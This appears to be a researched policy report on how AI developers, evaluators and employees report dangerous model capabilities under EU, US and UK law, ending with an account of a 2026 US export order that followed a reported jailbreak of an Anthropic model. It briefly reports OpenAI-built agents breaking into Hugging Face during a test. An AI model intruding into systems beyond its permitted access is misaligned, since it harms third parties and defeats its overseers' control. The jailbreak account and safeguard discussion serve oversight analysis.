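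However, a finding does not always undermine the justification. A developer might have assumed from the start that its model had a dangerous capability, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4, and argued in its report that safeguards would contain it. If a later test confirmed the capability, the justification might change little, and the developer could wait for the next routine update.

The company should complete an update "within a reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds for it, and must give it to the AI Office within five business days of confirming it. Confirming an update means obtaining the approvals that the company's own procedures require, so the five days start after those approvals, not when a scientist sees the result. If the company is deliberately changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change.

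| What the AI Office receives from a signatory | Measure | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | 1.1, 1.4 | Confirmed within four weeks of the Article 52 notice and at least two weeks before market placement; sent within five business days of confirmation |
| Model Report | 7.7 | By market placement, or up to 15 business days later with an interim report |
| Update after a finding | 7.6, 7.7 | Completed within a reasonable time; sent within five business days of confirmation |
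| Routine update for the company's most capable models | 7.6 | At least every six months, with some exceptions |
| Incident: serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 9.3 | 2 days |
| Incident: serious cybersecurity breach | 9.3 | 5 days |
| Incident: death | 9.3 | 10 days |
| Incident: serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights obligations | 9.3 | 15 days |

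The incident deadlines run from the day a signatory learns that its model was involved, and they apply even if it only suspects, with reasonable likelihood, that the model contributed. A signatory would have ten days to report a death linked to its model, but it has no fixed deadline for reporting a test that shows the model could help cause thousands of deaths.

### Who has signed, and what the others owe

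The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that most of the relevant developers have signed the Code. The Commission's August 2025 list of signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice* reported that Meta refused to sign.

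A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under Article 55 but must show the European Commission that it meets them by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report its measures to the AI Office and explain why they are sufficient, for instance by comparing them with the Code. The company may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models.

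The reporting duty is less clear if a company that has not signed the Code makes a biological finding. It has not promised to deliver a Model Report, and Article 55 sets no deadline for reporting a risk assessment. The AI Office expects "proactive reporting" from every developer of a model with systemic risk, signatory or not, but this expectation appears only in the non-binding guidelines. If a non-signatory withheld a serious result, the Commission would have to argue that the company had failed to show adequate assessment and mitigation. With a signatory, the Commission could point to a specific broken commitment, but it would still need to establish a breach of the Act because the Code is not law.

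### Models that are not on the EU market

The Act is hardest to apply to a model that no one outside the company has used. Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market" from the definition of a general-purpose model. A developer could argue from this wording that it has no duties until release, but the European Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at the beginning of the main training run and require the developer to assess and mitigate systemic risk continuously from then on. The Article 52 notice also makes little sense if duties begin only at release, since it can be due before training ends.

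These early duties seem to depend on an intention to sell in the EU. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the notice as covering models with systemic risk "to be placed on the EU market". For such a model, the notice, the safety framework and the risk assessment all come before release, but the full test results are not due until the Model Report. A signatory that made a biological finding six months before launch could wait until launch to report it. If it cancelled the launch because of the finding, the Model Report would never be due, and the AI Office might know only that the model existed and how much computing went into it.

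These duties can, however, cover an unreleased version of a model already on sale, because the guidelines treat everything the developer builds from one main training run as the same model. If further training gave such a version a new biological capability, the developer would have to assess it, and a signatory might have to update the existing Model Report. Model Reports must also describe in general terms how the company's future models may differ in capability from its current ones (Measure 7.3), so one model's report might give the AI Office some warning about the next.

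A company may also keep a model permanently for its own use. The guidelines count this as placing the model on the market if the internal work is essential to a product or service for others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. A model that screens the requests European customers send to a chatbot would probably qualify. A model that writes most of the chatbot's code is a less clear case.

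The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) also treats a model as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. There is an exception for purely internal processes, but it does not cover models with systemic risk. Article 3(11) defines putting into service to include a company's "own use in the Union". The Act might therefore apply in full if a developer gave its staff in Dublin an assistant built on a model with systemic risk. If only its staff in San Francisco used the assistant, this rule would not bring the model under the Act.

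A developer based outside the EU has the same duties as a European one if it offers the model there. Under the guidelines, it can stay outside the rules only by clearly and unequivocally excluding distribution and use in the EU, including use in other companies' products. If another company builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU despite this exclusion, that company counts as the provider under the guidelines. It would then have to assess the model's biological risk, even though it had not trained the model and might never have seen the original test results.

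## What outside evaluators and employees may or must tell a government

No AI-specific law in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires a private evaluator to tell a government that a model has a dangerous capability. The reporting duties in SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws fall on frontier developers, and those in the AI Act fall on providers. The UK has no comparable statute. An outside laboratory that runs a virology trial on someone else's model is therefore free to say nothing. Whether it may speak depends mostly on its contract with the developer. Employees have no duty to report either, but whistleblower laws protect some who do.

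### What evaluators' contracts allow

METR has published more about the terms of its work than most evaluators, although it mainly tests what AI agents can do on a computer, not what models know about biology. It did its early work on GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements (NDAs). *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* says that METR had no right or responsibility to disclose its findings to anyone outside the companies.

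METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, again under a standard NDA, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the public summary. METR understood informally that the team would check only for confidential material, and METR changed no conclusions as a result of the review. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight. An NDA usually restricts what an evaluator can tell anyone outside the agreement, including a government agency, unless the contract makes an exception.

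The companies had less control over METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. They could not veto the public report, but each could redact its own non-public information, or leave the project silently any time before approving the use of that information. If a company had left after METR found something alarming, the public might never have learned that it took part. METR also acknowledged that its need for good relations with the companies affected its decisions, including which redactions it challenged.

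A developer can also limit what an evaluator examines. In July 2026, agents built on OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an internal OpenAI test. Hugging Face disclosed the breach five days before OpenAI revealed that its models were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). METR and the research group Redwood Research later investigated the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that they examined 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as in scope. Similarly, in a biology evaluation, a developer could give evaluators only a version of the model that refuses dangerous questions.

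### When the developer disagrees or stays silent

An evaluator can start by sending its finding in writing to the executives responsible for the developer's safety framework. The developer could not then plausibly say it was unaware, and a reassuring public statement might count as materially misleading under California law. In the EU, the evaluator's report may also reach the AI Office through the developer's Model Report.

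Evaluators can sometimes disagree with a developer in public. METR wrote in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) that Anthropic's original evidence alone would probably not have persuaded it that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. METR accepted that conclusion because of later evidence, including its own evaluations.

Once a model is on sale, an evaluator may be able to repeat its test on the public version and report the result without using confidential information. METR could freely publish the parts of its GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation that relied only on information that had since become public. But repeating METR's tests on the public version may reveal less than the original evaluation, because OpenAI had also given METR a "railfree" version of the model and access to its raw reasoning. An evaluator also cannot repeat a test on the public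 version if the developer shelves the model or keeps it in-house.

An evaluator that breaks its NDA to warn a government risks a lawsuit and the loss of access to future models. A court might refuse to enforce the NDA against a warning made in the public interest, but the evaluator could not count on that. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* finds that California's law does not protect evaluation providers from retaliation for making a report or helping a government investigation. METR discloses that it works with the UK's AISI and gives technical assistance to the European AI Office, so it knows whom to contact, but those relationships would not by themselves release it from a developer's NDA.

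Evaluators have the most bargaining power before testing starts, when they can ask for a clause that lets them report a severe finding to a named agency. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) recommends that legislators extend whistleblower protection to outside evaluators and make that protection override confidentiality terms. One proposal would go further and require verification bodies to refer certain findings within 72 hours.

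### What employees may report under SB 53

Under California's SB 53, as the Institute for Law & AI points out, a developer need not tell the state's Office of Emergency Services that a catastrophic risk has created a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety. But some of its employees may report that danger to other authorities, even if no death, injury or other incident has occurred, and the law prohibits retaliation against them.

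This protection applies to "covered employees", whom SB 53 defines as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A scientist who runs uplift trials should qualify, but an engineer who comes across the results in a shared folder might not. The Institute expects the term to include most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could limit it to a few specialists. Companies often hire contractors for red-teaming, but contractors are not covered unless they work long-term and full-time and can persuade a court that they are really employees.

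For SB 53 to protect an employee, the employer must also be a frontier developer. In January 2026, the Institute could use public information to identify only OpenAI and xAI as having passed the computing threshold. Employees of other companies may need to find out how much computing their employer has used before they know whether the law protects them.

To meet the danger test, the employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the developer's activities pose the danger, but does not have to prove it. A large uplift result for a model due to go on sale next week with weak safeguards would make a strong case. If the company had secured the model and was retraining it, the danger would be harder to call specific and substantial. The employee must also link the danger to a catastrophic risk, which means judging whether a single incident could reach the law's threshold for casualties or damage.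 The Institute worries that people will stay silent because they cannot calculate this.

SB 53 protects a covered employee who takes this information to:

- the California attorney general;
- a federal authority;
- a person with authority over the employee;
- another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem.

The list of recipients does not include the Office of Emergency Services, although that office receives developers' own reports. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI cautions that the term may not include members of Congress. The law also does not expressly protect someone who goes to the press, even in an emergency. According to FindLaw's copy of the provision, a developer may not use a contract to prevent disclosures to the listed recipients, so an NDA should not stop an employee from reporting to them.

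Any employee, covered or not, can also use California's general whistleblower law if the company appears to have broken a rule. For example, if executives told customers that tests had found no biological uplift when they knew otherwise, an employee could report the suspected false statement to any government agency, including the Office of Emergency Services.

Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel through which covered employees can report anonymously. They must send monthly updates to the person who made the report and brief the board every quarter. An employee needs only good faith to use the channel, but needs reasonable cause to believe there is a danger or violation to be protected from retaliation. An employee who reported a hunch in good faith could therefore have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

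An employee who suffers retaliation can sue for damages, legal fees and a court order. The state's penalty for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a company with revenue above $500 million. The employee may risk much more. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported median pay of about $557,000 a year for Anthropic engineers, roughly half of it in equity. Foreign employees may lose their visas along with their jobs. Employers elsewhere have argued that safety staff who raise concerns are only doing their jobs and so are not whistleblowers. That argument should be weaker under SB 53, which defines covered employees by their responsibility for risk.

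New York's general whistleblower law is broader than California's in some respects. It covers contractors and, according to the Institute, significant harm to even one person. At the federal level, Senator Chuck Grassley's proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would cover contractors and unpaid advisers. *Whistleblower Protections for AI Employees* says the bill would also let them share possible trade secrets with oversight bodies despite an NDA.

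### The EU: a wider group of people, but a breach to report

The EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive protects far more people than SB 53. It covers employees, the self-employed, shareholders, board members, volunteers and trainees, as well as people who work under a company's contractors, subcontractors and suppliers. A scientist at an outside laboratory that tests a developer's model could therefore be protected.

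But the information must concern a breach of EU law, and a dangerous capability is not in itself a breach. A scientist would have a stronger case if the developer had put the model on the EU market without assessing or reducing the biological risk. If the developer had done both properly, the scientist might have nothing to report under the Directive. The scientist might also have nothing to report if the AI Act does not yet cover the model because nobody has offered it in the EU.

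Under the European Union directive, a developer cannot successfully sue the reporter for breach of secrecy or disclosure of trade secrets if the conditions are met. These include that the reporter had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach. Public disclosure can also qualify, for example when the authorities have failed to act on an earlier report or the public faces imminent danger.

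The AI Office opened its own reporting channel, the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, in November 2025. Anyone professionally connected to a provider of general-purpose models may use it, anonymously and in any official EU language. A secure inbox lets officials ask anonymous reporters further questions. The AI Office confirms receipt within seven working days and says within fourteen whether it can handle the case, according to eucrim, a journal of European criminal law. It should then describe any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases.

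Legal protection from retaliation for reports about the AI Act began on 2 August 2026. According to guidance from AIWI, the whistleblower-support group that Koch founded, it covers people whose contracts come under EU law. An employee in San Francisco could send a report but might have to rely on the AI Office's promise of confidentiality. AIWI also describes the tool as open to information about activities that could endanger health, even without a clear breach. A person might therefore legitimately use the tool to report a capability finding alone, without being sure of protection under the Directive.

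An evaluation company that wants to report in its own name could consider the European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool*, which requires complainants to identify themselves. The tool covers alleged infringements by providers of AI systems, so it may not cover a complaint about a model that nobody has yet built into a system.

### The UK: danger is enough, but the recipient is uncertain

The Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects workers in Great Britain by amending the Employment Rights Act 1996. According to UK government guidance, the worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and shows a listed type of wrongdoing, such as a danger to health and safety. The wrongdoing need not have happened yet if it is likely to, and the Act does not require a breach of the law or 50 potential casualties. A biological finding could qualify, although an employer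 might argue that a test result shows only that harm is possible, not likely.

The worker must also choose a proper recipient, such as the employer or a "prescribed person". Prescribed persons are regulators and similar bodies that the UK government lists in a 2014 order, together with the subjects each may handle. Even an expert body must be added by legislation. The Security Industry Authority's *Greater protection for whistleblowing to the SIA now in place* (2026) announced that the authority, which regulates private security firms, had become a prescribed person a month after ministers laid the necessary legislation before Parliament. AISI may not be on the list, so a worker should check the current version. The Health and Safety Executive, which handles risks to the public from work activities, might arguably be an alternative. For other recipients, the worker must usually meet stricter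 conditions, such as having already told the employer.

The Act voids any term in an agreement between a worker and their employer that would prevent a protected disclosure, but it doesn't void such a term in an NDA between a developer and an evaluation company. An evaluation company's employee in London could challenge a dismissal, but the Act would not stop the developer from ending the company's access.

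| | California SB 53 | EU Directive | Great Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has protection | Employees of frontier developers with responsibility for serious risks | People with a work-related connection, including suppliers' staff | Workers |
| Could a bare biological finding qualify? | Yes, if it meets the danger test | Only if it points to a breach | Yes, if it shows a likely danger |
| Main outside recipients | Attorney general; federal authorities | AI Office; national authorities | Prescribed persons |
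| Protection for going public | None expressly | In limited cases | In limited cases |

### What government testers may pass on

CAISI and AISI test models largely by agreement, so what they may do with a result depends partly on what each developer has agreed to. In August 2024, Feiner reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic will share their models with the US government* that the two companies would give CAISI's predecessor access to major new models before release. The Trade Secrets Act, a federal criminal statute, also prohibits US officials from disclosing a company's confidential business information unless the law authorises it. Under that Act, CAISI may alert another agency with a legitimate need to know, but may not publish the details freely.

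AISI is part of a government department and can brief ministers and security officials, subject to any terms it has agreed. Its research agenda, quoted in the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, describes its work as revealing worrying capabilities and weaknesses in safeguards, and sharing ways to reduce the risks.

The two institutes have shared findings. Their governments signed a partnership agreement in April 2024, and later that year the institutes published joint pre-release tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, with the developers' consent. This cooperation does not establish that either institute must tell the other about every dangerous result. A developer should ask whether findings will be shared before it grants access.

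The US, the UK and the EU also belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The network focuses on common methods for evaluating models, so membership doesn't give one government a right to another's confidential findings.

### Reporting without spreading the dangerous detail

A report needs enough information for officials to judge the finding, but a full transcript could help an attacker. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours as much transparency as possible, so that readers can assess an evaluation's quality and limits and, where feasible, repeat it. According to the UK AI Security Institute's summary of the proposal, evaluators should still withhold sensitive biological or cyber datasets and the details of successful jailbreaks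 (methods of getting round a model's refusals). Experts have not agreed on exactly what to share and what to withhold.

For a biological finding, the main report can usually cover the following without giving a recipe:

- the exact model version, and whether its safeguards were on;
- who took part, what they could use without the model, and how much better they did with it;
- the statistical uncertainty and the main weaknesses of the test;
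- who has access to the model, and any planned release date;
- what the developer knows and has done about the result;
- a contact who can supply the restricted evidence.

The reporter should put the prompts that worked, the model's answers, the test questions and any corrections to a laboratory procedure in a separate annex. The reporter should first send a short notice without technical detail, then ask the agency for an encrypted channel and the name of someone qualified to read the annex. These precautions matter particularly in California, where SB 53 sets no confidentiality or anonymity requirements for whistleblowers' reports to the attorney general.

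METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes precautions that a smaller evaluator could copy. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename and lets only the researchers evaluating that model see its answers. It encrypts certain sensitive files so that only authorised devices can open them. Staff learn to leave revealing words out of calendar entries, which may appear on screens outside meeting rooms. METR disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in 2026 and later probed its systems, but it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

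Public-records laws create another risk, because a journalist or an attacker can use them to request an agency's files. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports and developers' incident reports from California's public records law. An evaluator's voluntary letter about a finding that is not an incident would not clearly fall under either exemption. The federal Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold classified material and confidential commercial information.

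The EU's rules on access to documents require the Commission to refuse a request if disclosure would undermine public security, and the AI Act adds confidentiality duties. In the UK, AISI's parent department can withhold information under exemptions for national security and for information given in confidence, but it must weigh the public interest when it uses the national security exemption. Anyone submitting a report should mark the annex as confidential and explain the danger of releasing it, so that an official handling a request years later understands the risk.

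## The June 2026 order restricting two Anthropic models

In June 2026 Amazon researchers found a way past the safeguards on one of Anthropic's newest models, and the US government learned of it. Within days the Commerce Department restricted that model and a closely related one, although nobody had publicly shown that either had caused harm. The concern was hacking, not biology, but this is still the clearest case so far of a government restricting an AI model because of what people might do with it.

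### Eighteen days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they share an underlying model that can find and exploit software vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests for potentially harmful cybersecurity work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work.

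At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter, quoted in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located". This included foreign nationals living in the United States and those on Anthropic's own staff. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and set no end date. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

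Lutnick relaxed the order on 26 June, but only for Mythos 5. His second letter exempted a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios, which saw the letter (*Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He could change the list at any time. On 30 June he withdrew the controls on both models, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

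### Two accounts of the trigger

Both sides agree that the order followed a report of a jailbreak. Anthropic says the Amazon researchers prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities, and that in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The two sides disagree about how much this mattered and how Anthropic responded.

*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out the government's case as described by David Sacks, the former White House AI czar. Sacks said that the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and reluctantly turned to export controls when it refused. An administration official similarly said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the government had first tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. Another blamed the company's "recklessness" in Fox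 Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It said the technique had uncovered a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. In later tests, Anthropic found that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried, even its own much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. The source said officials gave no details in their first call and only asked for Fable 5 to be taken down within 90 minutes.

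The public technical evidence favours Anthropic, but Anthropic produced most of it. Some outside support comes from more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, who signed an open letter asking the government to lift the restrictions, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. A person close to the company also told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it. The accounts of the phone calls come largely from unnamed people with a stake in the dispute, so it is uncertain whether Anthropic turned down a reasonable request.

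Some reporting suggested that the order was also motivated by concern that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy its abilities. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that this report relied on a single source and that Anthropic says officials never raised the matter.

### The terms of the lifting

Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) lists three commitments by Anthropic that Lutnick recorded in his letter of 30 June. The company would search for security risks and deal with them, cooperate with officials on release protocols and standards, both for existing models and for later ones, and tell the government about malicious activity. The Commerce Department kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments", as quoted by Thomas,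 Freifeld and Seetharaman of Reuters. Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order, points out that the letter gave no criteria for reimposing the controls and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

Anthropic also trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic says that CAISI tested both the new safeguards and those in place when the order arrived, and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. In a statement quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, Lutnick attributed the order's withdrawal to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models.

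Anthropic publicly promised more than the three commitments in the letter. It said it would give government partners expanded early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to their safeguards. If its next model were unusually capable in biology, federal testers might therefore discover this before release. Anthropic also promised to notify officials when it finds significant jailbreaks or patterns of misuse, but this would not cover the results of an uplift trial it ran on its own model.

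### The letter and its two legal grounds

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, which the Commerce Department issues through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Such a letter imposes a licence requirement immediately, without public consultation, and the government does not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* reports that the department had used these letters fairly regularly for exports of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those letters concerned specific customers who might be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, and they often preceded a public rule. None of them imposed anything like a licence requirement for every foreigner in the world.

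The letter cited two grounds, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was section 4817(b)(1), a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that covers emerging and foundational technologies that are "essential to the national security of the United States". Under the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense § 4817*, several departments must first identify the technology through a joint process that includes a public comment period. The Commerce Secretary must then set appropriate controls, and may do so on an interim basis by informing a single exporter that it needs a licence. The section does not require any prior misuse or harm. An export control expert told Reuters that the Commerce Department had never used this power before.

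The other ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations, which BIS administers. It lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach certain foreign military intelligence users or be put to a military-intelligence use. The users are intelligence or reconnaissance organisations of the armed forces of China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and a few other countries. BIS's *Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country) to certain military-intelligence end uses* defines the uses more narrowly than the name suggests, as making, operating, maintaining or otherwise working on listed military items in support of such an organisation.

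Section 744.22(b) also requires only a risk, not actual harm. BIS reviews licence applications under it with a presumption of denial, so applying for licences was never a promising way for Anthropic to restore foreign users' access to Fable 5, and negotiation offered a better chance.

A model's capabilities can thus trigger export controls, even though neither provision sets a capability threshold. Officials consider who might obtain an item and what that person could do with it, and a test result can help show the latter. They don't necessarily have to show that the model adds to what an adversary already has. Hoefer distinguishes controls based on incremental risk, which depend on that comparison, from controls based on the mere presence of a sensitive capability. Anthropic's defence relied on the comparison, with other AI models as the baseline. Its evidence would be relevant under section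 4817, which requires the departments that identify a technology to consider its development abroad and whether controls would limit its spread. Section 744.22(b) has no such requirement.

### Is a model an item, and is using it an export?

Both grounds apply only if the export rules cover what is being exported. Mayer Brown writes that the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as controlled technology. "Technology" in these rules means information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say which item he meant. A Biden administration rule had extended controls to the weights of advanced models, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

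Rozenshtein suggests that a model's answers could count as technology if they contained information needed for something the rules already control, such as equipment or software for cyberattacks. That would give the government an argument, but the Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that Lutnick's letter restricted the two models by name and did not mention particular kinds of answers.

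Remote access creates a bigger difficulty, because a Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and gets a reply while the model stays on a server. BIS's *Export* defines an export as sending an item out of the United States or releasing "technology" or source code to a foreign person inside the country. BIS advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 place remote use of cloud software outside these rules if no technology or source code is transferred. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring such access within the rules, which suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it.

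The government's best argument may be based on distillation, in which a rival sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. If foreign laboratories can extract a model's abilities this way, giving them access begins to look like transferring the technology. The Harvard Law Review essay cites a precedent against this argument. Engineers can sometimes work back to a program's source code from its object code, the machine-readable form, yet the rules do not treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as an export.

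The objection is much weaker for Anthropic's foreign employees who work directly with the weights, because the weights are the model. Export law probably could apply to those employees, and it could also apply to a plan to send the weights to a data centre abroad.

### The worldwide reach and the missing review

Section 744.22(b) concerns military intelligence bodies from listed countries, but the order covered every foreign person, including, for example, a nurse in Canada. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for using that worry to justify such a broad licence requirement. The government could argue that an intelligence officer can open an account from anywhere under a false name. That is a reasonable argument for identity checks, and perhaps for a short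 suspension while a company introduces them, but it would be a weaker argument for a permanent worldwide restriction.

Members of Congress from both parties questioned the procedure. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter from Rep. Liccardo's office, four of them asked whether the department had completed the interagency and public notice process before treating the models as an emerging technology. They also asked what evidence supported the finding about military intelligence and whether officials had tested competing models to the same standard.

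Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary who heads BIS, answered some of these questions at a House hearing, as S&P Global (2026) reported in July. He confirmed that the order had not gone through an interagency review and said none was required. The State, Defense and Energy departments review licence applications, he said, but do not have to approve an is-informed letter. He declined to say whether Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, and he named CAISI as the body that assesses models for the Commerce Department.

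His answer works for section 744.22(b), under which BIS may inform a company without consulting other departments. It is less convincing for section 4817(b)(1). Interim controls under that section apply to technology that the joint process has identified, so skipping the process seems to leave nothing to control. The government would need to show that it had already identified models of this kind, or that interim controls can come before identification. Kessler also told legislators that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the voluntary testing arrangements in Executive Order 14409. President Trump had signed that order ten days before the letter.

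### Legion LegalTech v. United States

Only one lawsuit gave the courts a chance to settle these questions. Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, sued the US government in Washington, DC, on 23 June. It asked the court to cancel the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It mainly argued that the order exceeded the Commerce Department's powers under the Export Control Reform Act.

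Legion also argued that the emergency powers law protects the model and its answers from sanctions as "informational materials", a category that includes books and films. The Harvard Law Review essay treats the export regulations as lacking this protection. But section 4817 bars the Secretary from controlling technology described in the relevant part of the emergency powers law. The argument could therefore matter for at least one of the government's two grounds, if a court accepted that a model resembles a book.

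No court ruled on the order, because Legion dropped its case after Anthropic restored access (Spencer Fane, *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, 2026). The government therefore did not have to defend its reading of the law and can use it again. A short order is hard to challenge because the government can lift it before a judge reaches the merits. Anthropic, which had the most direct interest in suing, chose to comply and negotiate.

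### Was the order retaliation?

Some commentators suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in 2026 the company had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to expel the company. Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with comparable hacking abilities. Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce everything in the Amazon report. If so, the report's findings don't explain why the government chose these two models.

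However, the complaint came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic with little reason to want Anthropic's models banned. The government lifted the order in under three weeks. On 26 June, OpenAI said it had delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request and restricted access to a small group of vetted partners. This weakens the claim that officials singled Anthropic out. The two companies were still treated differently, since OpenAI received a request before a full launch, while Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties three days after a full launch.

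The public evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be true. Officials may have been sincerely worried about the jailbreak and also less patient with a company they already distrusted. Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. BIS need only find an unacceptable risk and does not have to publish its reasons, so outsiders would struggle to tell a sincere order from a punitive one.

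### Applying the precedent to a biological finding

If a controlled trial showed a large biological uplift from a model already on sale, section 744.22(b) would fit poorly, because it concerns foreign military intelligence and the main fear would be a small group making a pathogen. Section 744.4(b) of the same regulations covers that danger directly. It lets BIS require a licence because of an "unacceptable risk" that an item will contribute to chemical or biological weapons work "anywhere in the world", according to BIS's *Restrictions on certain chemical and biological weapons end-uses*. BIS does not have to show that an attack has happened or that a government is behind the weapon.

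| | Section 4817(b)(1) | Section 744.22(b) | Section 744.4(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| What officials must find | An emerging or foundational technology essential to national security | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use, or of use by military intelligence, in listed countries | Unacceptable risk of use in chemical or biological weapons work |
| Is harm required? | No | No | No |
| Where the risk must lie | Not specified | Listed countries, and their military intelligence bodies anywhere | Anywhere in the world |
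| Approach to licence applications | Normal export licensing procedures, with intelligence advice on request | Presumption of denial | Case by case, with refusal if the export would materially contribute to a weapon |

Uplift evidence would also be useful under section 744.4 when a foreign customer applied for access. BIS must refuse a licence if it considers that the export would make a "material contribution" to a chemical or biological weapon. A trial that measured how much the model helped people would inform that decision, but BIS would also consider the customer's identity. A vaccine laboratory in Denmark might get a licence for the same model that BIS denied to an unknown company. Licensing each customer separately could work for a specialised model with fifty customers, but hardly for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users.

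Under section 744.4, BIS would still have to establish that the model was an item subject to the regulations and that remote use was an export. The section's wording may also make a blanket ban harder to justify, because it refers to a specific export or to specified items going to "a certain end-user". Rozenshtein's theory about answers might be stronger here than it was for hacking, if a model gave a foreign user information necessary to produce a pathogen that the export rules already control.

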